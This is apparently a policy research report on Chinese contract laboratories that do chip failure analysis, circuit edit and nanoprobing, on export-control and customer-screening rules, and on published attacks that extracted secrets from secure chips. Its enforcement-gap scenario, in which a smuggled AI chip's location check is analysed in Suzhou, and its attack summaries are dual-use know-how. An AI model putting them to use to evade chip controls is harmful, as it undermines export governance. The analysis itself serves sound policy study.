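If a laboratory's entry omits a service, that is weak evidence that the laboratory doesn't offer it. MA-tek's 2019 entry listed nanoprobing and "FIB analysis" but not circuit edit, though the FIB analysis may have included circuit edit.

Accreditation records can help confirm that a laboratory does failure analysis. They are less useful for circuit edit, because accreditation covers a laboratory's ability to get reliable test results, and a circuit edit produces an altered chip.

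### The laboratories

The table covers eleven candidates. The entries for CEPREI, GRG Metrology, CTI, Giga Force and SGS come from general knowledge of those companies, so the documented count excludes them.

| Firm | Owner | Mainland cities | Failure analysis | Delayering and ion beam work | Circuit edit and nanoprobing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintech Nano | Private, mainland | Suzhou, Nanjing, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing, one in Fujian province | Yes | Yes | Both; smallest node for edits unknown |
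| Sushi iST | Private, mainland | Shanghai, Shenzhen, Suzhou | Yes | Yes | Circuit edit; nanoprobing unknown |
| MA-tek (Shanghai) | Taiwanese; sale of 80% pending | Shanghai, Suzhou, Xiamen, Shenzhen (some may be offices) | Yes | Probable | Both in Taiwan; mainland unknown |
| MTT | Private, mainland | Shenzhen, Suzhou, Beijing, Xi'an, Shanghai, perhaps Chengdu | Yes | Ion beam; delayering probable | Neither stated |
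| MSSCORPS | Taiwanese | Nanjing, Shenzhen, Shanghai | Probable | Probable | Both in Taiwan; mainland unknown |
| Eurofins EAG | Other foreign | Shanghai | Mainly materials analysis | Ion beam | Unlikely |
| CEPREI | State | Guangzhou and elsewhere | Probable | Probable | Unknown |
| GRG Metrology | State-controlled | Guangzhou and elsewhere | Probable | Probable | Unknown |
| CTI's chip-testing unit | Private, mainland | Hefei and elsewhere | Probable | Probable | Unknown |
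| Giga Force | Private, mainland | Shanghai and elsewhere | Probable | Probable | Unknown |
| SGS | Other foreign (Swiss) | Several | Probable | Probable | Unlikely |

The best evidence on Wintech's nanoprobing is a stockbroker's report, *国内半导体第三方检测分析稀缺标的* (Huatai Research, 2025). It repeats a claim from Wintech's prospectus that the company was the first commercial laboratory on the mainland able to nanoprobe single transistors. It adds that the method can "ultimately" locate faults in 3 nm logic chips and measure currents at the level of femtoamperes (one femtoampere is about 6,000 electrons a second).

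Wintech's 3 nm claim therefore covers measuring transistors as well as imaging them, though the word "ultimately" leaves some doubt about how routinely its engineers do this. Wintech was first, but rivals may have bought similar equipment since, and Wintech would probably advertise it if it still had no competition.

Sushi iST counts as a delayering supplier because it sells physical destructive analysis, which practically requires removing layers. If it has a nanoprobe, it would be the second laboratory, after Wintech, to offer both circuit edit and nanoprobing.

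MTT, founded in Shenzhen in 2012, is a more general business. Besides chips, it tests circuit boards, polymers and metals, and it is approved to test civil aviation fuel. MTT describes its ion beam service as "non-site-specific cutting", in which the operator does not need to choose an exact cutting point beforehand. This is a reasonable way to examine the inside of a material, but it is no use for a circuit edit, which has to hit one particular wire.

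MTT's website is inconsistent about how many laboratories the company has, probably because the company is expanding faster than it updates the site. The company description gives five cities, but elsewhere the same page mentions laboratories only in Shenzhen, Suzhou and Beijing. The company history for 2025–2026 adds Chengdu "and other locations".

The probable count of failure-analysis laboratories leaves out only one candidate, EAG's Shanghai laboratory, because EAG presents it as a materials laboratory. A looser definition would include it.

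### The count

| Group | Documented firms | Documented sites | Firms including probable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chip failure analysis | 4 | 13–19 | 10 |
| Also delayering and ion beam work | 2 | 2–9 | Up to 10 |
| Circuit edit and nanoprobing at 7 nm or below | 0 or 1 | 0–6 | Up to 8 |

Of the four documented firms, Wintech has six sites, Sushi iST has three, and MTT has between three and six. MA-tek has between one and four, depending on how many of its addresses are only service points. If each of the six probable firms has at least one laboratory, and one of them, MSSCORPS, has at least the two it was running before it expanded to Shanghai, the total is at least 20 sites.

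The site counts for the narrower groups are less certain because companies mostly list services for the whole firm rather than for each site. Wintech, for example, might do circuit edits at all six of its sites or only in Suzhou. A company with several laboratories would probably put its circuit edit instruments in one or two of them and send samples there.

The documented count for the narrowest group is zero if both circuit edit and nanoprobing must reach 7 nm, and one if Wintech's claims are read less strictly. Wintech sells circuit edit and claims to nanoprobe chips at 3 nm, but it has not publicly claimed an edit at 7 nm. The upper figure of eight leaves out MTT and SGS and assumes that every other probable firm has both services, which is unlikely. Three or four seems a reasonable guess, counting Wintech and a few of the companies that specialise in chips.

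All four documented firms have addresses in Suzhou and Shenzhen, and three also have one in Shanghai. A chip designer in any of these cities can therefore choose between several nearby laboratories. There are many sites partly because the same few companies follow the same customers.

The count will also go out of date as companies open new laboratories. In early 2025 Huatai listed six Wintech laboratories, including one in Singapore. By April 2026 Wintech had added one in Beijing. It started building its Shenzhen and Qingdao laboratories in the second half of 2023, and the Qingdao laboratory was making a monthly profit by August 2024. So an established company can open a working laboratory in about a year if it can get the instruments.

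### Who owns them

Of the eleven candidates, five are private mainland companies, two are Taiwanese, and two belong to European testing groups. The state owns or controls the other two. CEPREI is an institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and GRG's controlling shareholder is a company owned by the city of Guangzhou.

If MA-tek completes its sale, MSSCORPS will be the only Taiwanese company on the list that controls its mainland laboratories, and the business MA-tek sells will probably have closer ties to the state than it does now.

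The two firms with documented circuit-edit services on the mainland, Wintech and Sushi iST, both have private mainland owners. EAG and SGS have their headquarters and many of their customers elsewhere, but a mainland customer is unlikely to go to either for a circuit edit.

Company size is a poor guide to which firms matter in contract failure analysis. A draft Hong Kong listing document (2026) from a general testing company ranks China's independent testing firms by revenue, using letters in place of names. The founding dates, headquarters and listing dates of the largest and third-largest firms fit CTI and Sushi respectively. The firm that appears to be CTI had testing revenue of RMB 6.1 billion in 2024, nearly 15 times Wintech's revenue that year. Much of its business is in fields such as food, consumer goods and environmental testing, which don't require nanoprobes or people who can use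 them.

### How big the market is

The most specific estimate of the market comes from QY Research, a firm that sells market reports. Wintech cites it for a figure of about RMB 5.49 billion (roughly US$770 million) for third-party failure and materials analysis of chips in China in 2025. Wintech's mainland revenue from the two services was RMB 454 million, so its share was

454 / 5,493 = 8.3%.

In earlier figures, Wintech's share varies with how the market is defined. Huatai, relying on Wintech's prospectus, puts the company's 2023 share at 4.23% of third-party chip laboratory work in China, but 7.86% of failure and materials analysis. Dividing Wintech's revenue by each share gives the size of the corresponding market.

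| Market in China | Year | Size (RMB billion) | Wintech's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All third-party laboratory analysis of chips | 2023 | 8.0 (implied) | 4.23% |
| Failure and materials analysis only | 2023 | 4.1 (implied) | 7.86% |
| Failure and materials analysis only | 2025 | 5.5 | 8.26% |

The wider market is almost twice as large because it includes reliability tests, which Wintech hardly sells. Neither share is wrong, but Wintech's 2025 summary gives the higher one, which makes the company look more important.

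These sources also have a financial interest in the subject. Wintech does not say in its summary whether it paid QY Research for the estimate. Huatai published its report for Wintech's stock-market listing, which another company in the Huatai group sponsored, and issuers normally pay their sponsors. Huatai's report repeats the prospectus's figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

The general testing company disclosed more about its arrangements. It paid the consultancy CIC RMB 600,000 for an industry report and stated that the fee did not affect the conclusions. The report ranks the company fifth among independent Chinese testing firms, but first in the narrower field of testing the communication functions of consumer electronics. A consultant can produce such a first-place ranking honestly, because most companies lead some category if it is defined narrowly enough.

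Huatai also forecasts that the whole third-party chip laboratory market will reach RMB 18–20 billion in 2027, which would require growth of 22–26% a year from RMB 8.0 billion in 2023. Failure and materials analysis grew by about 15% a year between 2023 and 2025, on the estimates above. At that rate, the whole market would reach about RMB 14 billion in 2027. Reliability testing could be growing faster, but the forecast looks optimistic.

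The market estimate also gives a rough check on the number of laboratories. Wintech's RMB 454 million, about RMB 480 million a year at MA-tek's mainland subsidiary and RMB 342 million at twice Sushi's half-year chip revenue add up to

454 + 480 + 342 = RMB 1,276 million,

or 23% of the 2025 market. Their true share is somewhat lower, because the MA-tek and Sushi figures are from 2026 and include reliability tests. This leaves at least RMB 4.2 billion for everyone else. If the others were all as large as Wintech, there would be about nine of them. If they averaged RMB 100 million, there would be 42.

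This calculation is the main reason to think that a few dozen firms sell chip failure analysis. It fails if QY Research has overestimated the market, or if its figure includes Chinese samples that laboratories analyse in Taiwan. But a much larger number of firms is hard to believe. CIC counts more than 53,000 registered testing providers in China and a market of RMB 488 billion in 2024, which is an average revenue of about RMB 9 million per provider. A top electron microscope can cost more than that, so a typical small testing company could not afford the equipment to analyse modern chips.

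Huatai compares Wintech with eight listed firms, but not all of them belong in the count. Two, 利扬芯片 and 伟测科技, mainly test chips in production, using electrical measurements to sort good chips from bad without opening them. A third, iST in Taiwan, sold its Shanghai business years ago. Two more, 思科瑞 and 西测测试, test components for military equipment and may do some failure analysis as part of that work. These two could raise the probable count to twelve.

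### Laboratories and instruments outside the count

In-house laboratories at foundries and large chip designers may have some of the best instruments in the country, but they do not normally sell analysis to outside customers. Wintech hopes to take over more of their work. Huatai lists as a risk for investors that customers will rely mainly on their own laboratories instead.

At the end of August 2024, a leading Chinese chip company that Huatai calls "Customer A" had RMB 65 million of outstanding orders with Wintech. These orders equalled about 16% of Wintech's revenue for the year and were four times the combined orders of the other four customers on Huatai's list. If Customer A did this work itself, the third-party market would shrink while the country's ability to analyse chips stayed the same.

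Universities are harder to count because they may rent out an instrument without advertising it as a chip-analysis service. MTT's ion beam service follows JY/T 0583-2020, whose prefix marks it as a standard from China's education ministry. The ministry would have had little reason to write rules for these instruments if universities rarely used them. University instruments are less suited to circuit edit, but they can delayer and image a recent chip.

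A list of commercial laboratories also leaves out work done by state institutes. Huatai says Wintech took part in a national project that used synchrotron radiation (very intense X-rays from a particle accelerator) to study the main components of advanced chips. It also names the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute as a Wintech customer. Military institutes publish less about their equipment, and they may be well able to analyse foreign chips.

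Commercial laboratories may also own instruments that do not appear in their service lists. A company might keep a nanoprobe for one large customer, or buy an ion beam instrument to cut slices and later train someone to edit circuits with it. Customs records and instrument makers' service contracts would reveal more of these machines than company websites do, because unadvertised instruments also need spare parts.

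## How laboratories screen customers and what the law requires

A chip owner who wants outside help has to find a laboratory that has the right instruments and will accept the job. To avoid helping an attacker, a laboratory would need to know who the customer is, who owns the sample, whether export rules restrict it, and what the work is for.

Laboratories say much more in public about keeping their customers' secrets than about screening customers. Non-disclosure agreements and information-security certificates reassure a chip designer that its layout file won't reach a competitor. They protect a customer who smuggled the chip in the same way, so they are not evidence that a laboratory screens anyone.

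### EAG's contract

Eurofins EAG's *Terms & Conditions* (2018) apply to jobs at EAG's American materials and engineering companies. They cite shipping rules from 2020, so the wording must be newer than the date suggests. Unless a signed agreement restricts it, EAG will "at our discretion, perform analyses for any entity requesting our services". The clause seems mainly meant to warn customers that EAG may also work for their competitors. EAG can refuse a job, but the contract lists no grounds for refusal.

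The contract treats whatever is left of a sample as the client's property. Each side also declares that, as far as it knows, it infringes nobody else's rights by sharing its confidential material, which can include product samples. A customer with a stolen layout file would be making a false declaration, but one who had bought a smuggled chip might honestly believe that he owned it.

EAG's terms for ordinary jobs contain no clause on export controls. Clients must warn EAG about hazardous samples and pack them lawfully, and they normally have to handle customs and import duties on samples they send in. EAG may well ask about export status in its quotations or when it ships a sample back, so the missing clause doesn't show that it never checks.

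Some university laboratories ask about export controls in their contracts. Texas A&M University's *Testing Agreement* requires customers to give written notice before they send export-controlled samples or information. Lehigh University's *Testing Services Agreement* (2025) also requires enough detail for the university to comply with the rules, such as the technology's export classification number. Universities have a particular reason to ask because many of their students and researchers are foreign citizens. These clauses depend on the customer's honesty, but a false answer would leave a written record for investigators.

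EAG leaves the purpose of its work largely to the client and performs only the analysis the client specifies. For "deformulation", or working out what a commercial product is made of, it recommends that the client check the relevant laws, patents and copyrights before using the results. This puts the legal risk of reverse engineering on the client, who knows more about the purpose but has less reason to be cautious.

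The confidentiality terms are much more detailed. EAG must protect a client's information for five years and show it only to staff who need it, but it does not breach the agreement if visitors see a client's work while touring the laboratory.

Confidentiality can also make it harder to report a suspicious job. EAG may disclose a client's information when the law requires it, and must normally tell the client first. If an engineer suspects that a customer wants to defeat a chip's location check, but no law requires EAG to report this, a voluntary report to the government could breach the contract on a plain reading. American law protects individuals who confidentially report suspected crimes to officials, so the contract may be less of an obstacle than it seems, but a company's lawyers would probably hesitate.

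### The Asian laboratories

It is unclear whether MA-tek, iST, MSSCORPS and Wintech Nano ask new customers who owns a sample or why they want it analysed. A laboratory could ask in an order form, in a private contract or through its salespeople, and outsiders would rarely see the answers.

Wintech's salespeople keep an information sheet on each customer, but the company describes it as a sales tool. MA-tek handles too many cases to investigate each one, but it could check a new company once, when it opens the account, and then process later samples quickly. That check would identify the customer but would not reveal a later change in what the customer sends.

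Circuit edit provides a practical check on customers regardless of policy, because the operator needs the designer's layout file. A customer who requests an edit without a layout, or with a file that carries another company's name, gives the laboratory an obvious reason to question the request. A missing file is much less suspicious when the request is for delayering and imaging, because customers with patent claims routinely send in competitors' chips.

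### What ITAR compliance covers

EAG says it complies with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and other items on a list of military goods. If a company that makes missile guidance systems asks a laboratory to find a fault in one of its chips, the laboratory must restrict access to the chip and its technical data. Unless it has permission, it can share them only with US citizens and permanent residents, even among its own employees. It therefore needs staff who meet this requirement, controlled rooms and separate files.

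A customer can reasonably take EAG's statement to mean that the company has these arrangements. The statement doesn't mean that the State Department has approved EAG's choice of customers, and it doesn't cover Nvidia's commercial AI chips, which are not on the military list.

This distinction matters because the ITAR control services as well as goods. An American laboratory generally needs authorisation to help a foreign customer test, repair or modify a weapon, even if no hardware crosses a border. If AI chips were on the military list, a circuit edit for a foreign customer would need the same authorisation. The chips instead come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly control goods, software and technology and cover services only in certain cases.

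Staff who handle ITAR work are probably more likely than others to notice a problem under the EAR, which is a modest reason to expect better screening at EAG than at a laboratory without such staff.

### When US rules reach a laboratory's work

If a company in Shanghai sends an Nvidia AI chip to EAG in California, the EAR do not stop the chip from entering the United States. But if EAG edits the chip and sends it back, EAG is exporting it, and exporting an advanced AI chip to China requires a licence. The licence requirement depends on the item and its destination, so it applies even though the chip came from China.

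If the customer wants only images, EAG can destroy the chip, but the images may themselves contain controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology is roughly the information needed to develop, make or use an item. A complete set of layer images from which an engineer could reconstruct an AI chip's layout would probably qualify, though a picture of a cracked solder joint is unlikely to.

If EAG shows a controlled layout to a Chinese citizen who works in its California laboratory, US rules treat this as an export to China, although the layout never leaves the building. This is one reason a laboratory needs to know a chip's classification even when the customer is American.

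The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, created a worldwide licence requirement in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) for technology used to develop or make gate-all-around transistors, including process recipes. The new entry doesn't cover layout files, which may still fall under older entries for particular chips. A laboratory that studies how a foundry made a 2 nm transistor may therefore face a different rule from one that maps the circuit.

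An export can require a licence because of who the customer is, even when the item alone would not. The Entity List names foreign companies that cannot receive goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction without a licence, often including items that anyone else in China could buy freely. EAG would probably need a licence to return even an ordinary American-made chip to HiSilicon, which is on the list.

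Checking names against the list misses unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule extending the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%, then suspended it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule would add stakes together, so it would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Control through board seats would not trigger the rule without that level of ownership.

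The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Until then, a separate company that Huawei wholly owns but BIS has not named could commission work without automatically triggering Huawei's restrictions. A laboratory that knew of the connection would still have good reason to ask whether Huawei was the real customer.

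### American engineers and foreign laboratories

One part of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, applies directly to services, even when no American product is involved. It forbids U.S. persons to support certain activities without a licence (August 2026 text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). U.S. persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

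In China these activities include work for military-intelligence organisations, missile programmes, and chemical or biological weapons. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may help such work. An American engineer at a Suzhou laboratory would therefore need a licence to edit a chip for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, even if the instrument were Japanese. BIS reviews applications for military-intelligence work with a presumption of denial.

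The provision doesn't cover all the help a Chinese AI company might want. An engineer who helps a cloud company defeat a location check so it can train commercial models is not obviously supporting military intelligence. Other rules may still forbid the work because of the chip's origin. BIS can also notify a person or company that a particular activity needs a licence, but only if the activity could involve support for one of the listed uses.

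Separate restrictions cover US persons who help Chinese companies make advanced chips. These apply mainly to supplying and servicing equipment at factories, and they exclude back-end steps such as assembly, test and packaging unless the step changes the chip's technology level. An independent laboratory that diagnoses faults is not a chip factory, so the restrictions probably don't cover most of its work. It is less clear whether they cover an in-house laboratory at an advanced foundry, because it may help engineers develop the manufacturing process.

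The rules also exempt individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless owners based in China or similar destinations hold a majority. An American who services equipment for a Japanese manufacturer would normally be exempt from the factory restrictions, but one who does the same work for Wintech or Sushi would not. The restrictions would affect him only if the work took him to a chip factory.

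### Controls on microscopes and ion beams

A mainland laboratory also needs instruments, many of which come from abroad. In September 2024 the United States added a category of electron microscope to its list of controlled equipment, under entry 3B903. The entry covers only instruments that meet all seven technical criteria given in the eCFR.

| Criterion | Likely use when copying a chip's design |
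|---|---|
| Stage placement accuracy better than 30 nm | Puts each image in the right place |
| Stage position measured by laser interferometry | Tracks movement over a large chip |
| Calibration within each image by laser interferometry | Corrects distortion inside an image |
| Images of more than 200 million pixels | Covers more of the chip at high resolution |
| Overlap between images below 5% | Avoids photographing the same area repeatedly |
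| Stitching overlap below 50 nm | Joins neighbouring images accurately |
| Accelerating voltage above 21 kV | Lets electrons penetrate further into the sample |

These features matter when someone wants to copy a whole chip. Suppose each pixel covers a square 5 nm across. An image of 200 million pixels then covers

200,000,000 × (5 nm)² = 5,000 square micrometres,

a square about 71 micrometres on each side. A die of 800 square millimetres would need 160,000 such images for a single layer, and small errors in their positions would make it hard to follow a wire from one image to the next.

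BIS cites reverse engineering and "chip design recovery" as its reasons for the control, which it says protects innovation in the United States and other supplier countries. The entry covers microscopes designed for recovering chip designs. It excludes machines designed to accept standard wafer carriers. Factories use these machines to inspect chips during production.

Most failure analysis doesn't need a microscope like this, because an engineer who has already located a fault just wants a good image of one small area. An electron microscope that takes excellent images but lacks laser-guided positioning falls outside 3B903, so the control doesn't stop Chinese laboratories from buying one.

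The 2024 rule also restricts software that turns electron microscope images into layout data, aligns the layers and produces a multi-layer layout or a list of the circuit's connections. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to export either the microscopes or the software to China. Exporters can send both without an individual licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. A Chinese company could still write its own software or adapt a microscope it already owns.

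Circuit edit instruments face much weaker controls. Entry 3B992 covers multifunctional focused ion beam systems that are specially designed for making, repairing, analysing or testing chips and meet either of two thresholds. One threshold is position feedback precise to 1 micrometre or finer, which any instrument for modern circuit edits should meet easily. EAG claims its finished edits are accurate to about 20 nm.

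But the entry carries only an anti-terrorism control, which does not by itself require a licence for China. A manufacturer could therefore sell an ion beam system to an ordinary mainland laboratory without a licence, unless another restriction applied to the buyer or its work, such as the Entity List or the rules on military users and advanced chip production. The same entry covers specially designed parts, so a laboratory such as Wintech can probably also buy American replacement ion sources.

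The United States thus restricts the microscope best suited to copying an entire design more tightly than the instrument that can alter a working chip. This makes sense for preventing copying, but much less for preventing tampering with governed chips.

Nanoprobing equipment is harder to classify. The same entry covers computer-controlled wafer probers with positioning finer than 3.5 micrometres, as well as electron-beam and laser systems for probing powered chips without contact. A machine that lowers needles onto one piece of a chip might count as a wafer prober, or its parts might fall under different entries. A stricter control applies to probing machines that work at 4.5 kelvin or below and accept wafers at least 100 mm across, but it would not cover EAG's nanoprober, which cools samples only to −20 °C.

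### Who else has to know their customers

Regulators have put more specific duties on other chip companies than on contract laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures to help foundries and companies that package and test chips comply with the AI-chip rules. These companies are obvious places for a check because they handle chips before the first sale. A contract laboratory usually receives a few samples and destroys them on most jobs.

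BIS tightened these controls in November 2026 and extended its rules to companies that rent out computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is now required when a party knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which are rated at about 15,800 units each.

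To show that it had no such knowledge, an exporter must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. BIS could ask laboratories for similar records, but the main changes in the November rule concern data centres, foundries, packaging and test companies, and exports to particular countries.

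A laboratory rule would be harder to design than the data-centre rule, because a single chip may be enough to reveal a design flaw, and a threshold based on computing power would miss a job that small. The rule would have to depend on the type of chip and the service. For example, it could require a check before a laboratory edits an advanced AI chip that the customer didn't design.

### Taiwan's list

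Taiwan's International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list in an update published on 10 June 2025. Taipei Times (2025) found the names on the agency's website the following Saturday, before any public announcement. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reports that the update added 601 entities, bringing the list's total to 10,844.

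Taiwanese companies need a permit to ship controlled items to Huawei or anyone else on Taiwan's export-control list, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). If Huawei sent a controlled chip to iST in Hsinchu for nanoprobing, iST would need a permit to return the remains. It is less clear whether iST would need one to send only a report, but that probably depends on whether the report contains controlled technology, as it does under US rules.

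The immediate effect on Taiwan's chip industry was small. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that local companies had already pulled back from the two customers.

The list mostly doesn't apply to a job that stays on the mainland. If SMIC delivers a sample to MSSCORPS in Shanghai and collects it there, nothing leaves Taiwan. Taiwanese rules could still affect instruments, technology or investment that a parent company sends from Taiwan. The parent can also impose stricter standards on its subsidiary, but not after selling control of it, as MA-tek plans to do.

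### Chinese law

A laboratory in mainland China has to obey Chinese law, whoever owns it, and that law allows a good deal of reverse engineering. Chinese rules on chip layouts permit copying for analysis, research and teaching, and Chinese courts do not normally treat taking apart a lawfully bought product as theft of a trade secret. A laboratory could therefore accept another company's chip without breaking Chinese law, though using what it learned to make copies might be illegal.

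It is less certain how these rules would apply to a smuggled chip or to an attempt to disable a built-in control. Hiding the chip from Chinese customs when importing it could be an offence in China too. Copyright law restricts the circumvention of some technical protections, and the chip's software might qualify. But a Chinese prosecutor would have little reason to protect an American location check aimed at China.

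The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 could discourage a laboratory from applying US restrictions to Chinese customers. It forbids organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and allows those harmed to sue. If Sushi cited the Entity List when refusing HiSilicon's samples, HiSilicon might sue it in a Chinese court. Sushi could avoid much of that risk by saying that it had no free machine time, which HiSilicon would find hard to disprove.

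Chinese law can also require a laboratory to cooperate with the government. Under the National Intelligence Law, organisations should support national intelligence work. The Data Security Law restricts giving foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China, so a laboratory might need Beijing's permission before sharing a customer's file with American investigators. These laws apply to privately owned laboratories such as Wintech as well as to state institutes.

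### A restricted chip in a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a Chinese cloud company has an Nvidia chip that an exporter sent to China without the required US licence. The company takes the chip to a Chinese-owned laboratory in Suzhou and asks it to analyse the circuit that signs the chip's location reports. Neither the company nor the laboratory is on the Entity List, no Americans work on the job, and the laboratory already owns the instruments.

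The chip is still under US jurisdiction in Suzhou. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids people to buy, store, use or service such an item if they know it was exported illegally. In principle, this can apply to a Chinese laboratory. The United States already claims similar authority over foreign companies that use certain Chinese chips. In May 2025, TrendForce notes, the US government said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without a licence would violate US export rules.

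A case against a laboratory would probably depend on what it knew. Chinese companies own some advanced Nvidia chips that they bought lawfully, either before the restrictions or under a licence, so possession alone doesn't prove smuggling. A laboratory that never asks where a chip came from may be able to say it didn't know. US rules count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but an investigator would have to show that the laboratory had reason to be suspicious.

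| Rule | Does it apply to this job? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on smuggled items | Yes, if the laboratory knows about the unlawful export | BIS and the Justice Department, from outside China |
| US rules on technology | Clearly if the laboratory receives controlled US files; uncertain for images it makes itself | The same agencies |
| Entity List | No, while both companies are unlisted | BIS, which could add either company |
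| Rule on support by US persons | No, without an American participant | BIS and the Justice Department |
| US instrument controls | They do not stop ordinary use of instruments bought lawfully | BIS, when the laboratory next needs US equipment or parts |
| Taiwan's export list | No, because nothing leaves Taiwan | None in this case |
| Chinese law | Probably allows the analysis; uncertain for disabling the control | Chinese courts and authorities |

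If the customer were instead a military-intelligence organisation and an American engineer took part, the rule on US persons would apply to the engineer. If the laboratory were EAG's in Shanghai, its parent company would have to consider its American businesses and customers. The Chinese-owned laboratory has less to lose, unless it also depends on foreign customers or American equipment.

US officials have no power to search a laboratory in Suzhou or seize its records. They could charge its managers, but usually couldn't have them arrested unless they travelled to a country willing to extradite them. Putting the laboratory on the Entity List would be a more practical penalty. Its suppliers would then normally need a licence to ship it American spare parts or new instruments. Japanese or European machines with little American content might remain available, depending on those countries' rules.

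BIS would have to learn about the job before it could impose that penalty. The current rules do not generally require a Chinese laboratory to report the job, and the customer has good reason not to disclose it.

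## Attacks on secure chips that used hired or shared laboratory equipment

An owner who finds a laboratory that will accept a smuggled chip still needs someone to get a secret out of it. Published attacks on other secure chips show what people have achieved with failure-analysis instruments and how long the work took. They provide less evidence about hiring equipment, because in the best-documented cases the attackers owned the instrument or worked at a university that probably did. The rental costs are mostly the attackers' estimates of what someone else would pay.

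### Tarnovsky and the Infineon chip

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist with a small consultancy, Flylogic, announced that he had hacked a security chip made by the German company Infineon. The chip was a Trusted Platform Module, which stores a computer's encryption keys and is meant to protect them even from someone who has the computer. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, Tarnovsky got inside the chip and intercepted the instructions passing between it and the memory. He said the technique would work on the whole family of Infineon chips, which included those in satellite TV equipment and the Xbox 360.

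Press accounts of the attack do not give the chip's process node. Security chips of that generation mostly had features of 130 nm or more, so this chip's features were probably far larger than those of a current AI chip.

Tarnovsky seems to have owned his main instrument, a focused ion beam workstation. Xakep (2010) describes him as the owner of one and prices a used one at a quarter of a million dollars. A photo caption in MIT Technology Review's *Hope in Hardware* (2010) confirms that he used such a machine, but not that he owned it.

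CBS News reported that the work took six months, while *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reported about nine. In Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), Tarnovsky estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, and said he could now repeat the attack and reach a chip's data in six or seven hours.

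If the development work costs *D* and each chip then costs *c*, the average cost over *n* chips is

*D*/*n* + *c*.

At the University of Illinois Chicago's rate of $178 an hour with staff assistance, seven hours cost $1,246. If *D* is $200,000, attacking one chip would cost about $201,000, and attacking a hundred would cost about $3,250 per chip. These figures are only a rough guide, because the hourly rate and the price used for *D* are 14 years apart.

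Renting would have made more sense for attacking the later chips than for developing the attack. A thousand hours at UC Santa Barbara's rate for outside users, $255 an hour, would cost $255,000, about the price of the used machine. Tarnovsky presumably didn't spend every working hour at the instrument, but someone who expects months of failed attempts has good reason to buy one.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it required too much skill to affect many users. A vice president added that "you are just attacking one computer". This is a fair answer for a secret that unlocks a single laptop, but it is less convincing for pirated satellite TV or unlicensed Xbox accessories, which Tarnovsky also mentioned, because a secret from one chip may be usable in many copies. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standards for these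 modules, called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment".

The security company IOActive bought Flylogic two years later. IOActive (2012) announced that Tarnovsky would become its vice president for semiconductor security and that it would open a larger laboratory in San Diego.

### The Berlin attacks on programmable chips

A customer who buys a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) sets up its circuits by loading a design file. The file can be worth a great deal to a competitor, so the customer encrypts it and the chip decrypts it at each startup.

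In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, then at the Technical University of Berlin, attacked this protection on a common 28 nm FPGA. They shone light through the back of the silicon to follow signals inside the running chip, and recovered the decrypted design data. They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days, including the time to work out the relevant parts of the hardware.

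The attack was not invasive, because the attackers did not have to thin or polish the silicon. Their optical resolution was about 1 micrometre, about 35 times the number in the process node's name. Small transistors therefore gave less protection than many people had assumed. An attacker doesn't need a sharp image of each transistor if he can distinguish the signal he wants from those around it.

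Some newer FPGAs can erase their key after too many restarts, a partial defence against optical probing, which needs many repeated measurements. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues chose a 20 nm Xilinx chip with this feature for their 2018 attack, described in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*. They read its 256-bit decryption key while only the battery that preserves the key was powering the chip, so its defences could not react. They needed less than seven hours to locate the key storage and work out its layout.

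The instrument was probably the university's own, because two of the five authors belonged to its semiconductor devices group. The other three belonged to its telecommunications security group. They assume that a real attacker would most likely rent a laser microscope at a failure-analysis laboratory or a university. Nobody tested this by trying to rent one, but the assumption is reasonable because laboratories such as Wintech Nano already sell this kind of laser scan for finding faults.

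Lohrke and colleagues told Xilinx about the weakness in December 2017 and proposed an additional circuit to protect the key. They warned that the problem extended beyond Xilinx, because other manufacturers' chips keep secrets in similar memory.

Renting has since become less necessary. Researchers adapted a cheaper laser station and extracted a key from a 20 nm FPGA with about $100,000 of hardware, at most a fifth of the previous cost. An attacker who can afford this hardware does not have to explain the work to a laboratory.

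### The Raspberry Pi challenge

In August 2024, the British computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller (a small processor for controlling devices). The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory. When nobody succeeded within a month, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* names four winners, including a team from IOActive that used a focused ion beam.

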